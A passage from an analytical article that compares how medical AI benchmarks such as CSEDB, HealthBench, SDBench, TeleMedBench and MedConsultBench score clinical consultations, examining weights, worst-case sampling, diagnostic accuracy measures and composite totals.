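| Recognising life-threatening symptoms | 5 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Avoiding lethal drug interactions | 5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Heeding a severe allergy | 5 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
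| Calculating doses | 4 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Diagnosing common diseases | 3 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Interpreting cases and test reports | 1 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 0.76 on diagnosing common diseases but only 0.48 on taking severe allergies into account, a weakness that testing diagnosis alone would not have revealed.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the safety of general-purpose models consistently lags behind their effectiveness. This is less certain, because the two groups of metrics use different scoring. A half-right answer gets 0 on a yes/no metric but perhaps 0.5 on one that gives partial credit. In the paper's list of metrics, 15 of the 17 safety metrics are yes/no, while 10 of the 13 effectiveness metrics give partial credit. The paper's text contradicts this list by describing only eight safety metrics as yes/no.

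Separating the two kinds of scoring reverses the result. These are simple averages of the six models' published scores, sorted according to the paper's list:

| | Yes/no metrics | Partial-credit metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 56% (15 metrics) | 71% (2 metrics) |
| Effectiveness | 51% (3 metrics) | 64% (10 metrics) |

Two of these averages are based on only two or three metrics, so they don't show that the models were better at safety. But they suggest that the gap in the headline figures may come from the scoring.

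The drop in scores on high-risk questions has the same problem. All 11 high-risk metrics are yes/no, and the models averaged 54% on them, compared with 56% on the lower-risk yes/no metrics and 65% on the lower-risk metrics with partial credit. Most of the 13.3% drop therefore seems to come from all-or-nothing scoring, and only a small part from the danger of the situation.

The weights had little effect on the comparison between models. A plain average of all 30 metrics is 59%, close to the weighted 57.2%, and the six models rank in the same order with or without weights. Weights could still change the ranking of two closely matched systems with different strengths. Developers can also use them to decide which failures to fix first.

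### The worst of several answers

A language model can answer the same question safely on one attempt and dangerously on the next, and an average score can hide this. Wang and colleagues took 60 questions, two for each metric, and had every model answer each question ten times. Worst@k is the expected lowest score among k of those ten answers, averaged over the 60 questions.

Suppose a model gives nine safe answers and one unsafe answer to a yes/no question. Its average is 0.9. Half of all possible samples of five answers include the unsafe one, so its Worst@5 is 0.5. Its Worst@10 is 0.

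DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for k between 1 and 3, but about 0.4 at k = 10. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds of their scores by k = 10, and even MedGPT lost about a third. These figures may be more useful than the averages to a hospital that expects thousands of patients to ask similar questions.

The size of the fall depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The main test used a temperature of 1.0. At 0.2, most models' scores fell less, although their order stayed largely the same. A hospital would need to run the test at the temperature it uses.

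A structured prompt also raised DeepSeek-R1's safety and effectiveness scores on the 120 questions that the team used to develop the prompt. On 60 new questions, only the gain in safety was still statistically significant.

The journal version of the study came out in December 2025 with the same six models, so its averages are for systems that are now well out of date. Wang and colleagues plan a second version with more than 25,000 cases and metrics specific to each department, which would bring CSEDB closer to the principle behind it.

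### HealthBench's plus and minus points

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. The Decoder, in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, reported that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and notes that language models generated most of the conversations.

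HealthBench has no fixed list of weighted metrics. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with positive points for things a good reply should do and negative points for things it should not. The score for one reply is

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test that anyone can run, illustrates this with the case of a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. A reply can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points if it invents clinical information and 2 if it is too technical.

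A reply that does everything right scores 22/22, or 1. If it also invents a clinical fact, it scores 14/22, or 0.64. A reply that ignores the patient's fear of needles but invents nothing scores higher, at 16/22, or 0.73. A reply with enough negative points can score below zero, but the average over all conversations cannot.

The points can depend on the patient, which is an advantage over CSEDB. Failing to ask about pregnancy might lose a system few points in a conversation about a sprained ankle and many in one about a drug that causes birth defects. But the points also reflect qualities other than risk, which is a drawback. In the insulin example, addressing the fear of needles earns more points than telling the woman to consult her doctor about the dose. Across the benchmark, 39% of criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, while the rest cover context, communication and following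 instructions.

HealthBench also sorts its conversations by theme, such as global health (21.9%) and emergency referrals (9.6%), rather than by department. A hospital can therefore learn whether a model recognises emergencies, but not whether it is safe to use in paediatrics.

At launch, o3 scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%. Doctors who wrote replies without AI scored 13%, which raises questions about what the rubrics reward. Doctors who could use replies from the April 2025 models scored 48%, almost the same as the models' 49%.

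Later scores are hard to compare with these. Inspect Evals ran 250 of the conversations in December 2025 with a different judge model, GPT-4o-mini. o3 scored 50.5%, almost ten points below its score at launch, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.2%. Someone who compared GPT-5.1's new score with o3's old one would wrongly conclude that the newer model was much worse.

By April 2026 OpenAI had released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*. It tests three kinds of tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three doctors wrote and revised each rubric, and long replies lose points. The Decoder, in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, reports launch scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 43.7 for doctors. Claude Fable 5 now has the top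 score on the LLM Stats leaderboard for this test, at 66.0. OpenAI chose conversations that were difficult for its own models, so these scores are not comparable with scores on the original test.

### Other ways to set criteria and weights

ClinConsensus, which Zheng and colleagues built at Alibaba, weights all its criteria equally. It consists of 2,500 Chinese cases from 36 specialties, each with 30 yes/no criteria. In a pilot, most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria to cover the important content, so the team settled on 30. They acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect the severity of errors, and they leave risk weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

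Their main score uses a threshold instead. It is called CACS@k, short for Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score. If a reply meets s of the N criteria, its credit is

credit = max(0, s − k + 1) / (N − k + 1)

and CACS@k is the average credit over all replies, as a percentage. With N = 30 and k = 10, a reply that meets 9 criteria gets nothing. Meeting 10 earns 1/21, or 4.8%, and meeting 20 earns 11/21, or 52.4%.

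The threshold of 10 comes from physicians' replies to 285 of the cases, which a separate group of physicians graded. The replies met an average of 10.19 criteria, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would have earned no credit.

GPT-5.2 did best of 11 models, meeting 52.1% of the criteria and scoring 32.9% on CACS@10. Grok 4.1 Fast came last, with 39.6% and 17.8%. The CACS@10 formula creates a large gap between the two scores by itself. If every GPT-5.2 reply had met exactly 52.1% of the criteria, its CACS@10 would have been 31.6%, slightly lower than its actual score. Zheng and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that many replies pick up scattered points without covering the case properly.

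The formula also rewards uneven performance. Two replies that meet 10 criteria each average 4.8%. If one meets 20 and the other none, the average rises to 26.2%, although the total number of criteria met is the same and the patient who receives the second reply gets a worse answer. CSEDB's Worst@k does the opposite by penalising a model for its occasional bad answers.

The models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the case-specific criteria about clinical content. Scores were especially low for drug interactions and contraindications. This supports having specialists write the criteria, because a generic checklist would have made the models look better than they were.

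*MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Clinicians from over 500 institutions reviewed its more than 700,000 tasks, which cover 24 main specialties and 91 subspecialties. For open questions, a judge model rates correctness, professionalism, safety and usefulness on a five-point scale. Task designers can weight these qualities by the task's clinical risk.

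That risk weighting applies only within each task. Every task counts equally towards the score for its area of ability, and the total score is the average of five areas. Safety and ethics is one of the five, so it makes up a fifth of the total, compared with about two-thirds for safety in CSEDB. The language models tested averaged 54.1 out of 100 overall but only 18.4 on safety and ethics. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 62.5 overall.

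The newest of these benchmarks is MedXIAOHE 1.0, which the Chinese company Xiaohe Health launched in July 2026. According to China News Service (中国新闻网, 2026), teams from 30 specialties helped to write its 1,000 questions, which focus on difficult cases. It scores six areas:

- a minimum standard of medical safety
- difficult differential diagnosis
- knowledge of the latest treatments
- use of text and images together within a specialty
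- managing the course of care
- coping with messy real records

The safety area covers contraindications, doses, critical illness and missed diagnoses. The launch report gives no weights or model scores and does not specify whether failing in this area limits a model's total score.

| Benchmark | Who writes the criteria | How risk affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| CSEDB | One to four specialists per department | Each metric has a fixed weight from 1 to 5, set by a panel of seven |
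| HealthBench | Doctors, separately for each conversation | Positive and negative points, which also reflect other qualities |
| ClinConsensus | Doctors, 30 criteria for each case | No risk weights; no credit for meeting fewer than 10 criteria |
| MedBench v4 | Clinicians, for each task | Optional weights within a task, equal weights in the total |
| MedXIAOHE | Teams from 30 specialties | Safety is a separate area |

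Specialists' time is the main practical obstacle. Zheng and colleagues estimate that each ClinConsensus case took a doctor 8 to 16 hours to write, depending on its difficulty, plus 2 to 4 hours for review. For all 2,500 cases, the writing alone comes to nearly 30,000 hours. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes having a group of language models, instead of doctors, judge the harm in each answer. That could make it practical to grade far more answers, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm in each specialty.

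### What a single answer leaves out

CSEDB and ClinConsensus each give the system a written case and grade one reply. A HealthBench conversation can include several earlier messages, but the system writes only the next reply. None of the three tests a full consultation, which Wang et al. and Zheng et al. both list as a limitation.

The biggest omission is that CSEDB doesn't test whether a system asks for the information it needs. A CSEDB question about a severe allergy has to mention the allergy, so the system only needs to notice it. In a real consultation, the system may have to ask first, and the models that Mohamed and colleagues tested lost a lot of accuracy when they had to do this. A system could therefore score perfectly on CSEDB's allergy metric and still prescribe penicillin to a patient whose allergy it never asked about.

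HealthBench partly covers this, since 594 of its conversations test whether the system recognises that information is missing and asks for it. But each test ends with the system's reply, so it can't show whether the system would understand the patient's answer, ask a sensible follow-up question or change its advice.

A single-answer test may also encourage long replies that cover every possibility. One of ClinConsensus's general criteria accepts conditional advice in place of a question. For example, a reply can tell the patient to watch a rash at home but seek help immediately if breathing becomes difficult. This can be good advice in a single message, but in a conversation it is often better to ask whether the patient is having trouble breathing now.

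These tests also cannot show whether a system will keep to a safe plan for the rest of the consultation. A written case presents the chest-pain patient's relief after nitroglycerin as one of the facts to interpret, but in a conversation he may mention it after the system has told him to call an ambulance. The system then has to keep advising him to call one while he argues against it.

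## The case for judging the diagnosis or the whole consultation

Two recent benchmarks avoid averages that let good results hide bad ones. Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) does this by scoring little beyond whether a system finds the disease and how much its tests cost. TeleMedBench scores far more, but it counts a consultation as a success only if the care plan, the conversation and the use of tools are all good enough.

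The example of the man with chest pain supports both approaches. A careful history doesn't help him if the system wrongly concludes that he has heartburn, and even the right diagnosis helps little if the system then books him a blood test for the afternoon instead of sending him for urgent care.

### How SDBench reveals and scores a case

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The system first sees only two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antibiotics have not helped. On each turn, the system can ask questions, order tests or give its one diagnosis,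 which ends the case.

A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case report and releases only what the system requests. It rejects vague orders, so the system has to name a particular blood test instead of asking for "blood work". It doesn't interpret results or offer hints.

The Gatekeeper also has to respond when a system orders a test that the original doctors never ran. At first it replied "Not Available", but this gave the system a clue that it was on the wrong track. It now invents a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without saying so. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Inventing results seems better than reporting every missing test as normal, as AI Hospital does, although nobody can know what the real test would have shown.

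A judge model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means the two are clinically identical or the system's answer is more specific. For a 4, the system must name the right disease but may miss a detail that would hardly change the patient's care. A 3 means a more serious error, such as the wrong cause or an unrelated diagnosis added to the right one. Only a 4 or 5 counts as correct. When doctors graded 112 of the diagnoses, they agreed with the judge model on all but five.

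The other metric is cost:

cost = $300 × number of visits + total price of the tests

All the questions a system asks before its next test order count as one visit. A program matches each test to an American billing code and looks up its price in a large health system's 2023 price list. Suppose an ECG costs $100 and a troponin test $50. If a system questions the man with chest pain, orders both tests and then gives its diagnosis, it spends $450, including $300 for the visit. If it asks him one more question between the ECG and the troponin test, that counts as a second visit and raises the total to $750, though the system learns much the same things.

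Scoring the diagnosis instead of the questions makes the reference standard less dependent on a panel's opinion about what a doctor should ask, because a published case usually ends with a diagnosis that later tests confirmed. It also avoids penalizing a system for an unusual but effective way of questioning. Nori and colleagues call qualities such as empathy critical, but they treat the simulated patient as an "oracle" that supplies facts and do not score communication.

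### MAI-DxO, a panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to take the test. It has one language model play five doctors who debate each step. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and "Dr. Test-Chooser" chooses up to three tests that best distinguish them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" argues for cheaper tests, and "Dr. Checklist" checks that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

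In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, which also ran on o3, considered early that the patient might have swallowed something poisonous on the ward. It asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a targeted test and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

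These are some of the 2025 results:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 and the low-cost version of MAI-DxO are almost equally accurate, but o3 spent more than three times as much. Even a benchmark devoted to diagnosis therefore needed a second metric to distinguish them.

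An updated study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO now diagnoses 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for doctors. According to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, much of the system's diagnostic ability comes from the underlying models, and the panel adds to it. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

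Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on the published cases. In 2025, the team held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the rest, so memorization probably didn't explain its results, but a 2026 model may have been trained on all 304 cases.

### The doctors in the comparison

The doctors' score depends heavily on the conditions they worked under. Nori and colleagues tested 21 doctors from the United States and Britain in 2025. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience across the group. They typed their questions to the same Gatekeeper and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They were barred from using search engines, language models and other outside sources, because the doctors could have found the published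 answers online. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304.

Doctors look things up in practice, and the newer study accounted for this. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, gives the doctors' accuracy as 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches. The test conditions therefore greatly affect the headline comparison. The 2025 paper described MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as the doctors, while Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described it as "more than twice as accurate".

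The comparison still left out specialists. IT之家 points out that specialists or teams from several departments would normally handle cases this complex. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, which is usually the right decision. In SDBench, however, a doctor can finish a case only by naming the disease, so one who would have made the right referral gets no credit. The 36% therefore doesn't mean that these doctors would have mishandled the other 64% of patients.

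Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe a second set of cases on the benchmark's web page, *SDBench*. These are more typical emergency cases, drawn from MIMIC, a database of hospital records with identifying details removed. MAI-DxO was right on 80% of them and doctors on 47%. That gap of 33 percentage points is smaller than the 47 points on the journal cases, but it is still large, which makes it harder to dismiss MAI-DxO as good only at rare diseases.

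None of the journal cases involves a healthy person or someone with a harmless complaint, so they can't be used to measure how often a system diagnoses a serious disease in people who don't have one. Emergency admissions probably have much of the same problem, because they exclude people the hospital sent home. An online clinic sees many patients with harmless complaints, and a system that suspected a rare disease in each of them would cause much needless worry and testing.

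The score also leaves out time. A system could keep ordering tests for the man with chest pain until it was sure of the diagnosis, and SDBench would count the cost of the tests but not the delay. Nori and colleagues write that a practical system would have to weigh factors such as waiting times in acute illness, discomfort and the risks of the tests.

### Top-1, top-k and differential accuracy

Diagnostic accuracy can mean several things, and the same answers can look mediocre or excellent depending on the definition. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's first choice matches the reference standard. Top-k accuracy is more lenient:

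top-k accuracy = cases with the right diagnosis among the first k / all cases

Top-k accuracy can only stay the same or rise as k increases. In *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*, a 2023 study of 52 cases, ChatGPT running GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of cases, in the top five in 81% and in the top ten in 83%. Doctors scored 50%, 67% and 75%. Comparing ChatGPT's top-10 score with the doctors' top-1 score gives a gap of 33 points, but the gap was about 10 points on top-1 and 8 on top-10, and neither was statistically significant.

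A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. Differential accuracy compares the system's list with a reference list. One simple version is the share of the alternative diagnoses in the reference list that the system named. A benchmark can also count an answer as a match if it is either the main diagnosis or one of those alternatives.

Suppose the reference diagnosis for the man with chest pain is acute coronary syndrome, and the reference alternatives are an aortic tear, pericarditis and a blood clot in the lung. A system lists pericarditis first, acute coronary syndrome second and heartburn third.

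| Measure | Result for this answer |
|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Wrong |
| Top-3 accuracy | Correct |
| Share of reference alternatives named | 1 of 3 |
| Match with the main diagnosis or a reference alternative | Correct |

Two of these measures count the answer as correct, although the system missed two of the deadliest possibilities.

SDBench uses a strict form of top-1 accuracy that marks a correct answer wrong if it also includes an unrelated disease. This makes more sense at the end of an investigation, when the tests are back, than early in an online consultation, when a doctor should keep several possibilities open. Models may also be weaker at this earlier stage. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* by Arya Rao and colleagues, in which the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but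 did worse at listing the alternatives.

### When diagnosis and treatment part

Results from Doctorina, an AI doctor made by a company in Cyprus, suggest that good treatment often doesn't follow from a correct diagnosis.

The company's benchmark, *Doctorina MedBench*, uses invented cases written by physicians. The company compared Doctorina with GPT-5 on 254 cases that both systems completed, but gave GPT-5 only a basic prompt.

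| | Doctorina | GPT-5, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 91.3% | 86.6% |
| Differential accuracy | 46.7% | 23.6% |
| Treatment accuracy | 54.5% | 37.6% |
| Critical conditions passed | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Average exchanges with the patient | 11.85 | 0.66 |

Doctorina's treatment accuracy was almost 37 points lower than its diagnosis accuracy. Some of the gap comes from the scoring. The treatment score depends on how many items in the system's plan match the reference plan and how many are missing, different or extra, and a full plan has many more chances to differ from the reference than a single diagnosis does. The treatment score therefore doesn't mean that nearly half the patients would have received bad treatment.

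GPT-5 averaged less than one exchange per case, so it often diagnosed the patient from the opening message, yet it was right 87% of the time. Doctorina held much longer consultations and was only 5 points more accurate on diagnosis, but 17 points more accurate on treatment. An evaluation of the diagnosis alone would miss this larger gain. The extra history may have helped mainly with treatment, for example by revealing an allergy or another medicine, though Doctorina's components for reasoning and for writing the final advice could also explain part of the gain.

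The comparison favours Doctorina in other ways too. The company deliberately restricted GPT-5, and the paper says the results do not show that Doctorina would beat GPT-5 in a similar workflow. The company also left out cases that either system failed to finish, including six of Doctorina's 261 attempts. The paper explains that Doctorina may withhold a final diagnosis when it lacks information. This can be sensible, but a patient who needed an answer would still not have received one.

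The same company also led a comparison with doctors. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) used 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Eight doctors from Poland took part, five of them specialists in family or internal medicine and three still in training. Doctorina, the doctors and four general-purpose models each questioned a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis and a plan. Physician reviewers then rated the proposed tests and treatment, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

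| | Top-1 accuracy | Main diagnosis or reference alternative | Choice of tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

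The ranking depends on what counts as a correct diagnosis. The doctors came last on top-1 accuracy, 25 points behind Doctorina. When the reference alternatives also counted, the doctors were only 12 points behind and moved ahead of GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini. They may often have chosen a reasonable alternative instead of the designated answer.

Claude Opus 5 was 8 points less accurate than Doctorina on the diagnosis but had slightly higher scores for tests and treatment. Doctorina's own diagnosis and plan also differed in quality in about a quarter of the 149 cases. In 23 cases, it named the right diagnosis, but reviewers rated its tests, treatment or both below "good". In another 14, it named the wrong diagnosis, but reviewers rated both its tests and its treatment as good or excellent.

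A wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right advice. If a man with chest pain is having a heart attack and the system diagnoses an aortic tear, it should still tell him to call an ambulance.

Most of the authors work for Doctorina's developer, so the study needs an independent repeat before anyone relies on the size of Doctorina's lead. In a second run, Doctorina still led the doctors by almost 24 points on top-1 accuracy. But its treatment score was about 8 points below Claude's, compared with 3 points in the first run, and in 22 of the 150 cases its top diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other. The comparison with the general-purpose models is also less secure because reviewers graded those models separately from Doctorina and the doctors.

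Nkansah and colleagues cite a review of 83 earlier studies that found no clear overall difference between generative AI and doctors, although AI did worse than expert doctors. Those studies don't show how today's models compare with doctors. The review also found that 76% of the studies had a high risk of bias, which may be the more relevant finding now.

### What TeleMedBench requires

Zhu and colleagues designed TeleMedBench for problems that a diagnosis score would miss. In one of their real cases, a patient who has had surgery for kidney cancer asks whether postponing a scan could delay finding a recurrence. When the doctor proposes more frequent CT scans, the patient worries about radiation. The diagnosis is already known, so a good consultation depends on whether the scan schedule is medically sound, whether the doctor's orders match it, and whether the patient gets a proper answer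 to both worries.

Each simulated patient's agenda includes questions, disclosures, corrections, pictures to share and reactions to the proposed care. The 996 cases contain 6,025 agenda items. About 62% of the speakers in the public cases are distressed, and a similar share volunteer information or questions.

Patients raise about three concerns, or agenda items, in each case from the medical journals, nearly seven in each real consultation, and nearly nine in each teaching case. Journal case reports include little about what the patient asked, so Zhu and colleagues had a model find the most similar Chinese online consultation and adapt the patient's behaviour from it. The concerns come from real people, but a Chinese patient online may not behave like someone in an American or British hospital.

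The system can use tools to look up documents, ask the patient to examine themselves or fill in a questionnaire, and calculate clinical scores. It can also record orders, referrals and follow-up plans, and later change or cancel them. Unlike in SDBench, no new test results arrive during the consultation, so the system has to decide what should happen next while it is still uncertain. This is closer to what an online doctor faces when talking to the man with chest pain.

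The metrics form three blocks:

| Block | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Clinical Decisions | Six aspects of the final care plan, with penalties for leaving out necessary care and for serious errors in any extra advice |
| Consultation Quality | Response to the patient's concerns, inappropriate communication, accuracy of medical statements, accuracy about images |
| Tool Use | Suitable use of tools, agreement between the conversation and the recorded actions, layout of the final note, commands that work |

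Zhu and colleagues tested models from 12 families on the public cases. In the main comparison, the best pass rate for all three blocks together was 23.4% when the system had access to the patient's original images and 22.4% with text only. The two figures don't cover exactly the same cases, because 39 of the 579 public cases require images.

Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash were among the leaders on Clinical Decisions, but their low pass rates on Tool Use lowered their overall results. All three would have ranked near the top on a benchmark that scored only the care plan.

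Whether they deserve to fall so far depends on what went wrong. If a system tells a patient that it has arranged an urgent referral but never records one, the patient may wait for a call that doesn't come, which is as dangerous as a bad plan. A final note with an entry in the wrong place is usually far less serious, but the note's layout counts towards the same block. A low pass rate for Tool Use could therefore reflect dangerous failures, clerical ones or both, and a hospital would want to know which before it rejected a model that makes excellent clinical decisions.

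Software can also fix some of these failures more easily than others. A hospital could have a program check the layout of every note, or keep a consultation open until the system has recorded the referral it promised. Poor clinical judgement is much harder to correct from outside the system. The overall pass rate is most useful for deciding whether a system is ready to use as it is. Someone who can still change the system will learn more from the results for each block.

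### Better decisions and more errors

The models that asked more questions and wrote more made better decisions but more medical errors. A diagnosis score would also hide this conflict, whereas TeleMedBench penalizes those errors under Consultation Quality.

Length alone could produce the extra errors, even if the system is no less accurate on any single claim. If each medical claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a consultation with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. With 60 claims, the chance is 45%.

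Zhu and colleagues also compared different models, which vary in many ways besides length, and not every model covered the same cases, so the link between length and errors may not be causal. To test this, researchers could run one model on the same cases with different limits on the number of questions and the length of replies. They could also report errors per claim alongside errors per consultation. If the rate per claim stayed the same, a developer could keep the questions and shorten the explanations.

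## Whether a total over many metrics means anything

A hospital choosing between two consultation systems usually wants a single score for each, but how that score is calculated can change which system ranks higher.

### Two systems and two winners

Suppose a benchmark scores two invented systems on five metrics:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Written record | 0.95 | 0.75 |
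| Communication | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Drug safety | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **0.85** | **0.81** |
| **Total if diagnosis counts double** | **0.79** | **0.825** |

System A wins with equal weights, but B wins once diagnosis counts more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other metrics. Measurement can't determine the right weight. A man with chest pain would probably prefer B, because A gets half its diagnoses wrong, even if it is polite and its notes are tidy.

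Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the weight each part of the consultation gets depends on how many metrics the designers split it into. If they split history into three metrics, for coverage, order and repetition, and each system gets its old history score on all three, A's lead grows from 0.04 to 0.09, although neither system has changed. This double counting is easy to miss because the designers never have to state that history counts three times as much as diagnosis. CSEDB's risk weights are debatable, but they are stated explicitly.

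### When every check must pass

If a benchmark uses gates instead of an average, the result depends heavily on how many there are. If a system passes each of n independent checks with probability p, it passes all of them with probability

pass rate = pⁿ

A system that passes each check 95% of the time passes all of them 70% of the time when there are 7 checks, 49% when there are 14 and 24% when there are 28. To pass all 14 in 90% of consultations, it would need to pass each one more than 99% of the time.

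Real checks are rarely independent. A system that misunderstands the patient may fail several at once, and if the same 5% of consultations failed all 14 checks, the overall pass rate would still be 95%. A hospital therefore can't tell from a low pass rate alone whether a system has one serious weakness or many small ones. Zhu and colleagues group TeleMedBench's 14 dimensions into three blocks, and a system that independently passed each block 62% of the time would roughly match the best system's overall pass rate of 23.4%.

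### What MedConsultBench's metrics reward

A total can't be better than the metrics it combines, and two of the metrics in MedConsultBench have serious faults. Qiao and colleagues designed the completeness metric to reward a system for collecting the necessary facts early. The formula is

completeness = coverage × 20 / T

where coverage is the share of the necessary facts that the system obtained, 20 is the maximum number of turns and T is the turn on which it made its diagnosis. The paper explains a score of 1.0 as full coverage at turn 1, with lower scores for later diagnoses. The formula gives very different results:

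| Coverage | Turn of diagnosis | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 20 | 1.0 |

A system that asks one question, learns one of the ten necessary facts and immediately guesses scores twice as high as a system that collects all ten over 20 turns.

This also makes the comparison with doctors hard to interpret. The doctors' sessions scored 1.785, so the maximum can't be 1.0, and the best model scored 0.81. A score of 1.785 could mean full coverage by about turn 11 or 62% coverage by turn 7. A score of 0.81 could mean 81% coverage at turn 20 or about 41% at turn 10. The doctors may have asked better questions, or they may have stopped sooner. Reporting coverage and the number of turns separately would show which.

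The other fault concerns safety. Qiao and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with three deliberately useless systems on 50 cases. One refused to give clinical advice, one asked every patient the same questions, and one gave arbitrary diagnoses and treatments.

| Metric | Refusal | Fixed questions | Arbitrary answers | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Core-diagnosis F1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
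| Plans free of serious safety errors | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Question-order violations (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The system that refused to help scored four points higher than GPT-5.1 on plan safety. With 50 cases, that gap could easily be chance, but the metric clearly can't distinguish a safe plan from no plan. Giving the man with chest pain no advice avoids harming him with a drug, but he may die of a heart attack.

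In the last row, the table gives a system that asks nothing a score of 1.00, the worst possible. Under the paper's definition of violations, that system commits none, so it should score a perfect 0.

### Does the total repair these faults?

Appendix I of the MedConsultBench paper explains how to combine the 12 primary metrics into one score, but Qiao and colleagues warn against choosing a system by that score alone.

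The calculation first reverses the metrics on which lower is better. It then puts each metric on a scale from 0 to 1:

z = 0.5 + (x − median) / (4 × IQR)

Here x is the model's score, the median is the middle score among the tested models, and IQR, the interquartile range, is the width of the middle half of their scores. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The total is a weighted average of these values:

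| Stage | Metrics | Weight of each | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 5 | 0.11 | 55% |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Treatment | 3 | 0.05 | 15% |
| Follow-up | 2 | 0.05 | 10% |

The two metrics based on doctors' habits, next question and question order, together make up 22% of the total, more than diagnosis does. The appendix describes adjusting the weights to match treatment outcomes and adverse events, but gives no figures for this.

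The scaling reduces the distortion from the completeness formula but doesn't remove it. For the 19 published models, a completeness score of about 0.9 or more earns full marks. The system that asks one question and guesses would therefore get the full 0.11 for completeness, while the best of the 19 models would get about 0.08.

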